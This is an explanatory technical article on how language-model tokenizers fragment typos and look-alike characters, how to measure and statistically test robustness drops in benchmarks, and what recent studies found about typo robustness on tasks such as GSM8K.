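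Real tokenizers have merges for many word fragments, so a typo rarely reduces a long word to single letters. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and multilingual BERT all have a single token for "doctor". GPT-4o's splits the typo into "doct" and "ro", Llama's into "do", "ct" and "ro", and BERT's into "doc" and "tro". When an edit splits a word into more or different tokens, this is called fragmentation.

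BERT's tokenizer uses a different algorithm, WordPiece. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) explains that WordPiece repeatedly takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. Pieces that continue a word have the prefix ##. With a vocabulary of cat, c, ##a, ##s and ##t, WordPiece keeps "cat" whole and splits "cst" into c, ##s and ##t. Another algorithm, Unigram, assigns each piece a probability and picks the most probable split of the whole text. For a simple typo, all these algorithms usually replace one familiar token with several smaller ones.

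### Characters missing from the vocabulary

Tokenizers can differ more on homoglyphs. Given "cаt" with a Cyrillic а, the small WordPiece vocabulary above has a match for the c but not for the а, so WordPiece replaces the entire word with a single unknown token, discarding the c it had already matched. The multilingual BERT vocabulary includes Cyrillic letters, so its tokenizer would probably split "cаt" into three pieces. According to *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), BERT's tokenizer also replaces any word longer than 100 characters with the unknown token, so a long unbroken run of letters or digits can be lost even without an edit.

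Older word-level tokenizers lose even more because they replace every word outside their vocabulary with the unknown token, so "cst" disappears as well.

Byte-level BPE never needs an unknown token, because its vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, which can represent any text. SentencePiece normally starts from characters instead, so some characters may be missing from its vocabulary. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes two ways to handle them. By default, the tokenizer replaces them with an unknown token. With byte fallback, the vocabulary also contains the 256 bytes, and the tokenizer spells out each missing character with them. The developer also sets the character coverage, which is the share of the training text whose characters get their own entries. GPT-SW3's tokenizer uses a coverage of 0.9999, so the rarest characters, together about 0.01%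 of the training text, fall back to bytes.

With byte fallback, "cаt" becomes c, а, t if the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter, and c, D0, B0, t if it doesn't. Byte-level BPE can produce the same results for this word, but the two methods can split other words differently. Byte-level BPE can merge one byte of a letter with a neighbouring character. For example, many Russian words start with the byte D0, so a tokenizer may learn a token for a space plus D0 and leave the letter's other byte on its own. This can't happen with byte fallback. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that merges don't apply to fallback bytes, so a character missing from the vocabulary acts as a boundary between the letters on either side.

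*SMILE* (2023) tested whether byte fallback improves a model's performance on social media text. The experiment replaced the 256 least frequent tokens of a SentencePiece vocabulary with bytes and trained a model on ordinary web text. The model scored 0.87 points higher on a set of social media tasks than an equivalent model without the bytes. The same change did not improve the score of a model trained on social media text. The paper suggests that bytes help with emojis and typos. Emojis are the more likely explanation, since most typos consist of plain letters already in the vocabulary.

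Some tokenizers use bytes for everything. The vocabulary of ByT5, a Google model from 2021, has only 259 entries, which are the 256 bytes and three special markers. It represents "cat" as 63 61 74, "cst" as 63 73 74 and "cаt" with a Cyrillic "а" as 63 D0 B0 74, so the letters around the edit always keep their tokens. But ByT5 needs more tokens for the same text. Altıntaş and colleagues measured 4.4 tokens per English word for ByT5 and between 1.14 and 1.75 for the other thirteen tokenizers.

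### Counting the changed tokens

Token-edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the clean token sequence into the edited one. Evaluators usually divide it by the number of clean tokens to compare texts of different lengths. Changing [cat] to [c, s, t] takes one substitution and two insertions, so the distance is 3. The clean word has one token, so the normalized distance is also 3. The table shows the distances for both edits, with normalized values in brackets.

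| Tokenizer | Tokens for "cst" | Distance | Tokens for "cаt" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE without a D0 + B0 merge | c, s, t | 3 (3) | c, D0, B0, t | 4 (4) |
| Byte-level BPE with that merge | c, s, t | 3 (3) | c, а, t | 3 (3) |
| SentencePiece with byte fallback, no entry for Cyrillic а | c, s, t | 3 (3) | c, D0, B0, t | 4 (4) |
| WordPiece without Cyrillic letters | c, ##s, ##t | 3 (3) | Unknown token | 1 (1) |
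| Word-level | Unknown token | 1 (1) | Unknown token | 1 (1) |
| Pure bytes | 63, 73, 74 | 1 (0.33) | 63, D0, B0, 74 | 2 (0.67) |

Token-edit distance can badly understate the damage. Apart from pure bytes, the lowest values in the table belong to the unknown token, which is the worst outcome for the model. The pieces c, s and t still contain two of the original letters, and a model could learn to recover "cat" from them. The unknown token is the same for "cаt", "cаr" and every other word with a character missing from the vocabulary, so the model can only guess the word from its context. An evaluator who reports token-edit distance should count unknown tokens separately.

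Typos that form real words have the same problem. If "car" has its own token, changing "cat" to "car" swaps only one token, but the model receives a valid token for a different word. Altıntaş and colleagues found that changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led 6 of their 14 models to a wrong answer, even though each word had its own token.

Normalized distances are also hard to compare between tokenizers that use units of different sizes. Suppose a subword tokenizer splits "What is the capital of Canada?" into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. If it splits the typo "Csnada" into three tokens, the normalized distance is 3/7, or 0.43. With a byte tokenizer, the same typo changes one of 30 tokens, for a distance of 0.03. Part of this thirteen-fold difference is real, because the byte tokenizer leaves the other letters of the word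 intact. The rest comes from dividing by a longer sequence.

### Letter changes and deleted words

Tao and colleagues used token-edit distance to investigate why models differ so much in how they respond to changed letters but so little in how they respond to missing words. They tested nine embedding models, with 23 million to 335 million parameters, and 18 large language models from nine families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They changed characters or deleted words in English text at 13 rates from 0 to 50%. Their main character-level edit replaced letters with random ones. They also tested keyboard typos as a variant, but not look-alike characters.

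The table shows the normalized token-edit distances they measured at a rate of 10%. The ratios come from unrounded distances.

| Tokenizer | Deleting words | Changing characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM and BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

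At higher rates the ratio falls towards 4, so Tao and colleagues give an overall range of four to ten. That range compares equal rates, not equal numbers of edits. Changing 10% of letters damages far more than 10% of words, so part of the gap comes from the larger number of edits. A single changed character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, roughly two or three times as many as the 1.0 to 1.7 altered by deleting a single word.

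Tao and colleagues scored the embedding models on how well their similarity ratings for pairs of sentences matched people's. All nine models kept 87% to 89% of their score on clean text when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were changed. The researchers also fitted each model's scores with a curve based on e^(−kε), where ε is the perturbation rate and a larger k means a faster decline. Across the models, k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for changed characters.

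For the large language models, the researchers compared each model's next-token probabilities after the clean text and after the edited text, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. To measure disagreement between models, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean at each edit rate and averaged the results. This spread was about 2% for deleted words in both groups of models. For keyboard typos, it was 5.5% among the eight large language models tested with them and 11.4% among the embedding models. For random letters, it was 4.8% and 14.2%, so the wider spread among embedding models isn't peculiar to random letters.

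### How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer

Tao and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that tokenizers cause the disagreement over changed characters. Among embedding models that share a tokenizer, the spread fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. This is suggestive, but models that share a tokenizer often also have similar architectures and training.

In one experiment, further training removed some of those differences. Tao and colleagues took eight text encoders produced by various methods and trained them all further in the same way, to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The spread fell from 14.3% to 2.8% for deleted words and from 29.7% to 13.0% for changed characters, where the models still differed considerably. This fits the idea that the same training can teach models to treat missing words alike, while their tokenizers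 still split misspelled words differently.

They also varied the damage to the tokens, while keeping the share of changed characters constant, by changing blocks of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones. Longer blocks fall on fewer words, so they break fewer tokens. As the block length rose from one character to twelve, the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread among the nine embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This supports the tokenizer explanation, but a twelve-character block can also wipe out a whole word. Some of the fall in the spread may come from the edits becoming more like word deletions, which models already handle similarly.

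The most direct test used CANINE, a model that reads individual characters, so fragmentation can't affect it. Tao and colleagues trained it the same way as three models with subword tokenizers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). With 10% of characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, and the others kept 49% to 55%. With deleted words, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only when letters changed, so it probably comes from reading characters rather than from being more robust in general. But CANINE still lost 30% of its score, compared with an average of 47% for the other three, so even if the tokenizer accounts for the entire gap, most of the loss would occur without one.

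The evidence is much weaker for large language models. Tao and colleagues publish the divergence for each of the 18 models at a character rate of 10%, and the values run from 0.241 to 0.363. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer but don't respond alike. Their values run from 0.266 to 0.363, most of the overall range. The spread calculated from these figures is about 5% both among the seven Qwen2.5 models and among all 18. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.266 and the instruction-trained version scored 0.318, a difference that must come from training.

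Tao and colleagues acknowledge that token-edit distance also does not fully explain the models' behaviour. At equal distances, deleting a word shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as changing a letter. The distance measures how many tokens changed, but not how much meaning they carried or how easily the model can recover it.

### Training models on misspelled text

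Further training can change how a model handles fragments, even if the tokenizer stays the same. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT embedding models on pairs of sentences with similar meanings. For one model, they replaced half of these pairs with pairs containing a clean sentence and a misspelled copy. With 10% of characters changed, the model trained on misspellings kept 59% of its clean score, and the other kept 52%. This gain is small, and smaller than CANINE's advantage from reading characters.

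Large language models improved more. After extra training on text with changed characters, their average divergence at a rate of 10% fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Extra training on text with deleted words reduced it by the same amount, although Tao and colleagues tried this on fewer models. Training on deleted words doesn't teach a model how fragments spell a word, so much of the improvement may come from a general tolerance of damaged text. The models also became less alike, with the spread for changed characters rising from 4.9% to about 12%.

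A lower divergence doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Tao and colleagues also tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with and without misspelled examples, to sort news stories by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2). Each cell of the table gives the accuracy after ordinary tuning, then the accuracy after tuning with misspellings.

| Model and task | Clean text | 5% of characters changed | 10% changed | 30% changed |
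|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AG News | 67% → 68% | 68% → 65% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 90% → 87% | 85% → 83% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG News | 76% → 72% | 78% → 73% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | 91% → 91% | 88% → 89% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

In their main discussion, Tao and colleagues highlight the top and bottom rows, where accuracy on clean text held steady. In the two middle rows, it fell by three or four points. All four results improved when 30% of characters were wrong, but three got worse at 5%, which is already more than twice the error rate that the copying studies found on phones. This kind of training may therefore do more harm than good for ordinary typing errors, even though it makes the model look much more robust in a stress test.

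## How to score the drop in performance

The same drop in accuracy can make a model look fairly robust or almost helpless, depending on whether it is measured against the clean score or against guessing. In the training experiment by Tao and colleagues, the ordinarily tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified 91% of clean film reviews correctly, and 55% when 30% of the characters were wrong. The drop of 36 points is 40% of the clean score. Each review is either positive or negative, so guessing would get about half of them right. The model's lead over guessing therefore fell from about 41 points to 5, a loss of 88%.

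The table defines the main scores. A₀ is the accuracy on clean text, Aᵣ is the accuracy at perturbation rate r, and b is the accuracy of guessing.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A₀ − Aᵣ | Extra wrong answers per question asked |
| Relative drop, D(r) | (A₀ − Aᵣ) / A₀ | Share of the clean score lost |
| Chance-corrected drop | (A₀ − Aᵣ) / (A₀ − b) | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
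| Area under the relative-drop curve | Sum of D(r) × Δr, where Δr is the gap between neighbouring rates | Loss over a range of rates |
| Flip rate | (Answers lost + answers gained) / questions | How often a result changes in either direction |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | How far the model's probabilities move |

In the last row, P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer on clean and edited text. M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the answers.

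### Absolute and relative drops

Suppose typos lower model A's accuracy from 0.20 to 0.14 and model B's from 0.60 to 0.42. The absolute drops are 6 and 18 points, but the relative drop is 30% for both. The absolute drop better shows how typos will affect users, who will get 6 more wrong answers per hundred questions from A and 18 more from B. But B is still the better choice, because it answers three times as many of the edited questions correctly. Evaluators should therefore always report accuracy before and after the edits alongside any drop.

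The relative drop is more useful for comparing how much of their ability different models keep. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it as the "Performance Drop Rate" because absolute drops may not be comparable between models and datasets with different clean scores. A negative value means the edits raised the score.

Evaluators should calculate the relative drop from the accuracy on the whole test instead of averaging it over individual questions. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that with averaging, a few improvements can outweigh many losses. A question whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a relative drop of 87.5%, while one whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop of −700%. If a model scores zero on the clean version of a question but not on the edited version, the drop is undefined.

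### Correcting for chance

On a four-choice test, a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.55 is a relative drop of 35%. Random guessing scores 0.25, so the model's margin above chance has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.30, a loss of 50%. If the chance score isn't subtracted, even a model reduced to pure guessing would show a relative drop of only 71%.

The value of b depends on how a confused model answers. *MuseBench* (2026) sets it to 1/K for a question with K options, which suits a model that guesses at random. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the score from always giving the most common correct answer. If that answer is C, and C is correct for 30% of the questions, a model that picks C whenever it is confused will score 0.30. With b at 0.30, the fall from 0.85 to 0.55 is 55% of the original margin over b.

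A model can score below chance, for example by giving replies the grader can't read, and the corrected drop then exceeds 100%. The correction is also unreliable for models that score close to chance on unaltered text, because it divides by the very small difference between that score and chance.

### The area under the curve

Suppose a model has the following relative drops.

| Perturbation rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
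|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

The plain sum multiplies each drop by the distance from the previous rate: 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.08. Dividing by the range of rates (0.30) turns these areas into average drops of 33% and 27%. If the test had stopped at a rate of 0.20, the plain sum would have been 0.05 and the average 25%. Readers can therefore learn little from an area score unless they know the list of rates, the summing rule and whether the evaluator divided by the range.

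Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no relative drop exceeds 1, and an area computed as a plain sum over rates up to 0.30 can't exceed 0.30. Readers can use this limit to check published figures. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) report areas as high as 0.766 over the same range in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, a comparison of diffusion and ordinary language models, so these areas can't be plain sums.

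The area also gives a lot of weight to heavy corruption. Half of the plain sum in the example comes from the rate of 0.30, which is more than ten times the error rate in the copying studies. For ordinary typing, the drop at the lowest rate is more informative than the area.

### Flips and divergence

The same drop in accuracy can come from very different numbers of changed answers, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in clean and edited form, with these results.

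| | Edited: right | Edited: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean: right** | 94 | 26 |
| **Clean: wrong** | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 52%, a drop of 8 points, but 36 of 200 answers have switched between right and wrong, so the flip rate is 18%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines a flip this way. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts every change of answer, including from one wrong option to another, so its rate is always the same or higher.

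Some results flip for reasons unrelated to the edits. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on the same 25,282 questions, with settings that should have produced identical answers, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that served the model flipped up to 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors caused these flips, and accuracy barely changed. They also tested two compressed versions of the model, which had similar flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.8 points less accurate. The flip rate therefore measures instability, which doesn't always come with a loss of accuracy.

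Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the flip rate with that of a harmless edit. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. In later tests, they matched the paraphrase to the edit under study by the share of tokens changed. A homoglyph test could use the same control, although homoglyphs usually introduce rare tokens and a paraphrase uses familiar ones.

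Divergence can detect changes too small to flip an answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.014. If it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer flips but the divergence is only 0.0008. Across many questions, divergence and the number of flips rise together. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that flips in compressed models grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence means about twice as many flips. The relationship may be different for edited text.

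A high divergence isn't necessarily harmful, since the probabilities may have moved towards the correct answer. Evaluators also need access to those probabilities, so Tao and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. The maximum divergence is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

### Sampling error with 200 questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the similar questions its makers could have chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. With 200 questions, the interval is about ±7 percentage points at 50% accuracy and ±5 at 85%.

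This formula is less reliable for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula also gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is standard and included in most statistics software. For 170 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 79.4% to 89.3%, while the simple formula gives 80.1% to 89.9%, so the choice matters mainly for smaller tests and extreme scores.

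A robustness test has an advantage over most comparisons because each edited question has a clean twin. In the example with 36 flips, treating the clean and edited scores as if they came from different questions gives a drop of 8 points ± 9.7, which is compatible with no drop at all. The paired calculation uses only the changes. With L answers lost and G gained, the standard error is

√[((L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)²) / n]

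For L = 26, G = 10 and n = 200, this is 2.9 points, so the drop is 8 points ± 5.8.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, a paired test that needs no such approximation. If the edits did no harm, each of the 36 changed results would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of at least 26 losses would then be 0.6%, which is good evidence of real harm.

Relative drops are less certain when the clean score is low. Suppose models A and B from the first example each answered 200 questions and gained one correct answer for every three they lost. Both have a relative drop of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 50% for A and from about 18% to 42% for B. The easiest way to calculate such intervals is a bootstrap. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the relative drop, and does this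 thousands of times to see how much it varies. Altıntaş and colleagues used 10,000 draws.

To compare two models, the evaluator should subtract one model's change from the other's on each question and then average the differences. Pairing can make much smaller differences detectable here too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a coding benchmark with 164 problems and models that solve about half of them. The smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

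Averaging works because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. Averaging more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Likewise, repeating random edits with new seeds can't compensate for a small set of questions. Tao and colleagues averaged each curve over at least 1,000 texts and found that redrawing the edits changed the averages by less than 0.3%, so one draw was enough, but a test with 200 short questions needs several.

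Selecting only questions that the model has already answered correctly produces a drop in score even when the text is unchanged. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any run, and the evaluator keeps only those it got right the first time. The clean score is 100%, but a second run on the same clean text would score about 80%. The evaluator should rerun the clean questions after selecting them and use the new score as A₀. Altıntaş and colleagues used a milder form of selection, choosing questions that over 70% of their models answered correctly.

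### Many conditions built on the same questions

A test with 200 questions and 32 noise conditions produces 6,400 edited results per model, but these results aren't independent. If a model can't name the capital of Australia, it will probably miss that question in all 32 conditions. The conditions are also all compared with the same clean score, A₀. If A₀ is 0.55 by chance instead of 0.50, an edited score of 0.40 gives a relative drop of 27% instead of 20%, and the drops for the other conditions are overstated too.

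The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 32 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 16.5 times what the simple formula gives, and the 6,400 results carry about as much information as 388 independent ones. Miller found that a similar correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

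The simplest remedy is to bootstrap whole questions, including all edited versions of a question each time it is drawn. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of the same question this way, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

Yadav and colleagues instead treat their 32 conditions as the observations in their significance tests. A low p-value here suggests that one model's advantage is consistent across kinds and amounts of noise. The test doesn't show whether the advantage would hold on a new set of questions, which is usually what readers want to know.

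### Measuring the dose

The same edited file can do more token damage to one model than to another. At a character rate of 10%, the token-edit distances that Tao and colleagues measured ran from 0.66 (Qwen2.5) to 0.86 (GTR-T5). An evaluator can record this dose as follows:

1. Save the clean and edited text of every question, and calculate the achieved character rate.
2. Run both versions of the full prompt through the tokenizer supplied with the model, and save the ID numbers.
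3. Calculate the normalized token-edit distance, the number of tokens before and after the edit, and the number of unknown tokens.
4. Save the model's result for each question, condition and random seed on its own row, next to these measurements.
5. Plot the drop against the character rate, then against token-edit distance, and then against the growth in sequence length, with intervals from a bootstrap of whole questions.

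The next table gives invented results for two models, apart from the two token-edit distances at 10%, which are the ones above.

| Model | Characters changed | Token-edit distance | Tokens, clean → edited | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 0.36 | 100 → 120 | 18% |
| P | 10% | 0.66 | 100 → 136 | 33% |
| Q | 5% | 0.46 | 110 → 138 | 23% |
| Q | 10% | 0.86 | 110 → 160 | 43% |

Q is clearly worse when the drop in performance is plotted against the character rate. When the drop is plotted against token-edit distance, all four points lie on one line, and the drop is half the distance. Q's weakness may therefore come from how its tokenizer splits misspelled words rather than from how the model handles the pieces. If the models had still followed separate lines, they would probably differ in more than the amount of token damage.

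The first plot is still the right one for choosing a model, because users make typos in characters and can't change the tokenizer. The second plot is for diagnosis, and it is less reliable where the edits produce unknown tokens. The sequence lengths help explain oddities such as the very small distances for a byte tokenizer.

### Drops caused by the scoring

Automatic graders often search a reply for a pattern such as "Answer: B", and they can miss correct answers even on clean text. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, pattern matching failed to extract an answer from 21.8% of replies by a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but only 0.1% of those by Gemma 3 27B. Such failures can reverse a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen 3 32B on MMLU under pattern matching but lost to it when people judged the answers.

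A steady rate of unreadable replies affects the clean and edited scores alike. The drop becomes misleading when the edits change how the model writes its reply, for instance by damaging the format instructions. Suppose 85% of replies are correct and 1% are unreadable before the edit, compared with 70% and 12% after it. The drop is 15 points, but accuracy among readable replies falls only from 86% to 80%. The evaluator should report both drops, because the unreadable replies may belong to harder questions, which could make the smaller drop an underestimate. The evaluator can also repeat the test with clean instructions. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) puts typos only in the problem text for MMLU and leaves the system prompt and answer markers unchanged.

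Homoglyphs can make a grader reject a correct answer. A model may copy "Cаnada" from the question, with its Cyrillic "а", and a grader that compares character codes will mark it wrong. Comparing Unicode skeletons solves this for answers made of words.

Evaluators can score a model without reading its replies by comparing the probabilities it gives to each answer option. Altıntaş and colleagues do this, dividing each option's log-probability by its length in bytes so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. With this method, the options should contain no typos or look-alike characters, because replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one adds a byte and changes the divisor.

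Length limits can also produce false drops. Edited text usually has more tokens, so a prompt that barely fits a model's input limit may exceed it after the edit, and some software will silently cut off the end, where the answer choices often are. Limits on the reply matter too. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that one small model gave a relatively high share of unreadable answers to competition maths problems when its reasoning was limited to between 128 and 512 tokens. If typos make a model reason at greater length, a tight limit will cause more wrong answers. The evaluator should count how many prompts and replies reach the limit in each condition, and raise the limit if the counts differ.

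Finally, the program that makes the edits may change more than it should. When Tao and colleagues deleted words, their program also tidied the spaces, so they tidied the clean text in the same way. Comparing against the original text would have exaggerated the differences between the models. Running the whole test at a perturbation rate of zero is a simple way to check for such changes. The score should match the clean one, apart from the small variation between runs.

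## What recent tests found

In recent tests, one typo for every ten words lowered the strongest models' scores on maths problems by about 1% and small models' average scores by up to 10%. Models differ much more when the text is more heavily damaged. When researchers inserted an invisible character after every character of the text, one model still solved 88.5% of the problems and another solved 10%. Far fewer tests have used look-alike characters, and their results conflict.

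Most of these studies use GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, or a version of it in another language, so their results are roughly comparable.

### What ordinary typos cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers the most models and languages. The researchers tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The researchers used MulTypo to add typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, in up to twelve languages. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), general knowledge (MMMLU), maths (MGSM) and translation (Flores200).

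The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost at the 10% rate, with each model's size in brackets.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (1B) | 5.7% (4B) | 3.7% (12B) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1B) | 7.9% (7B) | 4.3% (13B) |
| Qwen 3 | 5.7% (1.7B) | 8.2% (4B) | 5.7% (8B) |

Larger models lost less accuracy in two of the three model families. The real advantage of size is probably greater, because the smallest models score closer to chance on some tasks and so have less accuracy to lose.

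The effect of typos also varied by task. Qwen's XNLI score hardly changed at the 10% rate, while its Belebele score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Its MGSM score fell from about 40 to 27 at the 70% rate. The researchers concluded that typos harm multi-step reasoning most, and found similar declines on harder competition problems. The competition test had only 60 problems per language, so the margin of error on a single score is as much as 13 points.

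Instruction tuning raised scores but didn't make the models more robust. On MGSM, Gemma's tuned models dropped from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate. The researchers suggest that tuning may make models more fragile, since the tuned versions often lost at least as many points as the base versions. But the tuned versions started with higher scores, so comparing absolute drops makes them look worse.

The gap between scores on clean and mistyped questions also stayed almost the same whether the prompt included zero, one, three or five solved examples, even where the examples raised both scores.

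Losses varied by language. At the 10% rate, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but only 2.8% in French, and its English score rose slightly. The researchers attribute this to the amount of training data and to the models' familiarity with the Latin alphabet. Qwen's results only partly fit that explanation, since it lost 17.5% in Bengali but less in Russian (4.7%) than in English (5.6%). Some datasets lacked some languages, so part of the variation may come from the mix of tasks.

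MulTypo's typos may be milder than real ones. When the researchers tested Gemma 3 4B with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, it scored lower than with MulTypo's typos in 13 of 15 comparisons. On MGSM, the gap was half a point at the 10% rate, but at 70% the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's typos and 16.4 with Wikipedia's. Part of this gap arises because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

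Larger commercial models handle typos much better. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used MulTypo to test two large models and two small ones on GSM8K.

| Model | No typos | 10% of words | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
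| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

At the 10% rate, the relative drop was between 1.3% and 3.5%. At 70%, it was 6% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for Llama.

Some of the loss at high typo rates comes from questions that people couldn't fully recover either. Liu and colleagues had team members compare typo-filled versions of 45 prompts from six benchmarks with the originals. The meaning and key information survived in 88% of prompts at the 10% rate, 77% at 40% and 63% at 70%. GPT-5.2 still solved 91% of the GSM8K problems at the highest rate, probably in part because MulTypo doesn't alter numbers.

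Liu and colleagues also limited answers to 100 tokens, which is short for working through a maths problem, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that were cut off.

### Which typing errors do the most harm

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested each kind of typo separately. They ran five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, a programming test (HumanEval) and two multiple-choice tests. They used all 164 HumanEval problems and 200 questions from each of the other tests, and ran everything with five random seeds. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy for each kind of error.

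| Error | Example | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaces the right one | paper → pazer | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key replaces the right one | paper → paoer | 5.0% |
| Two letters trade places | sheets → sehets | 2.8% |
| Extra neighbouring key | pad → pasd | 2.1% |
| Doubled letter | paper → papper | 1.4% |
| Missing space | a week → aweek | 0.9% |

Of the six types of error, the two most harmful remove a letter, while the other four keep every letter of the original. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

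Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an older study, *Tokenization Falling Short*. In their tests of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 models, adding, deleting and replacing characters did more harm than shuffling the letters within words. GPT-4 Turbo kept high accuracy even on shuffled words. The study applied the two kinds of damage at different rates, so its comparison is less exact than the one by Hu and colleagues.

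The number of typos poorly predicts how much harm they do. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell steeply. When every word had one, accuracy on GSM8K was 30 to 40 points lower. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, although the total number of errors was similar. A reader can use the other letters and the rest of the sentence to guess a word with one wrong letter, but may be unable to guess a word with three.

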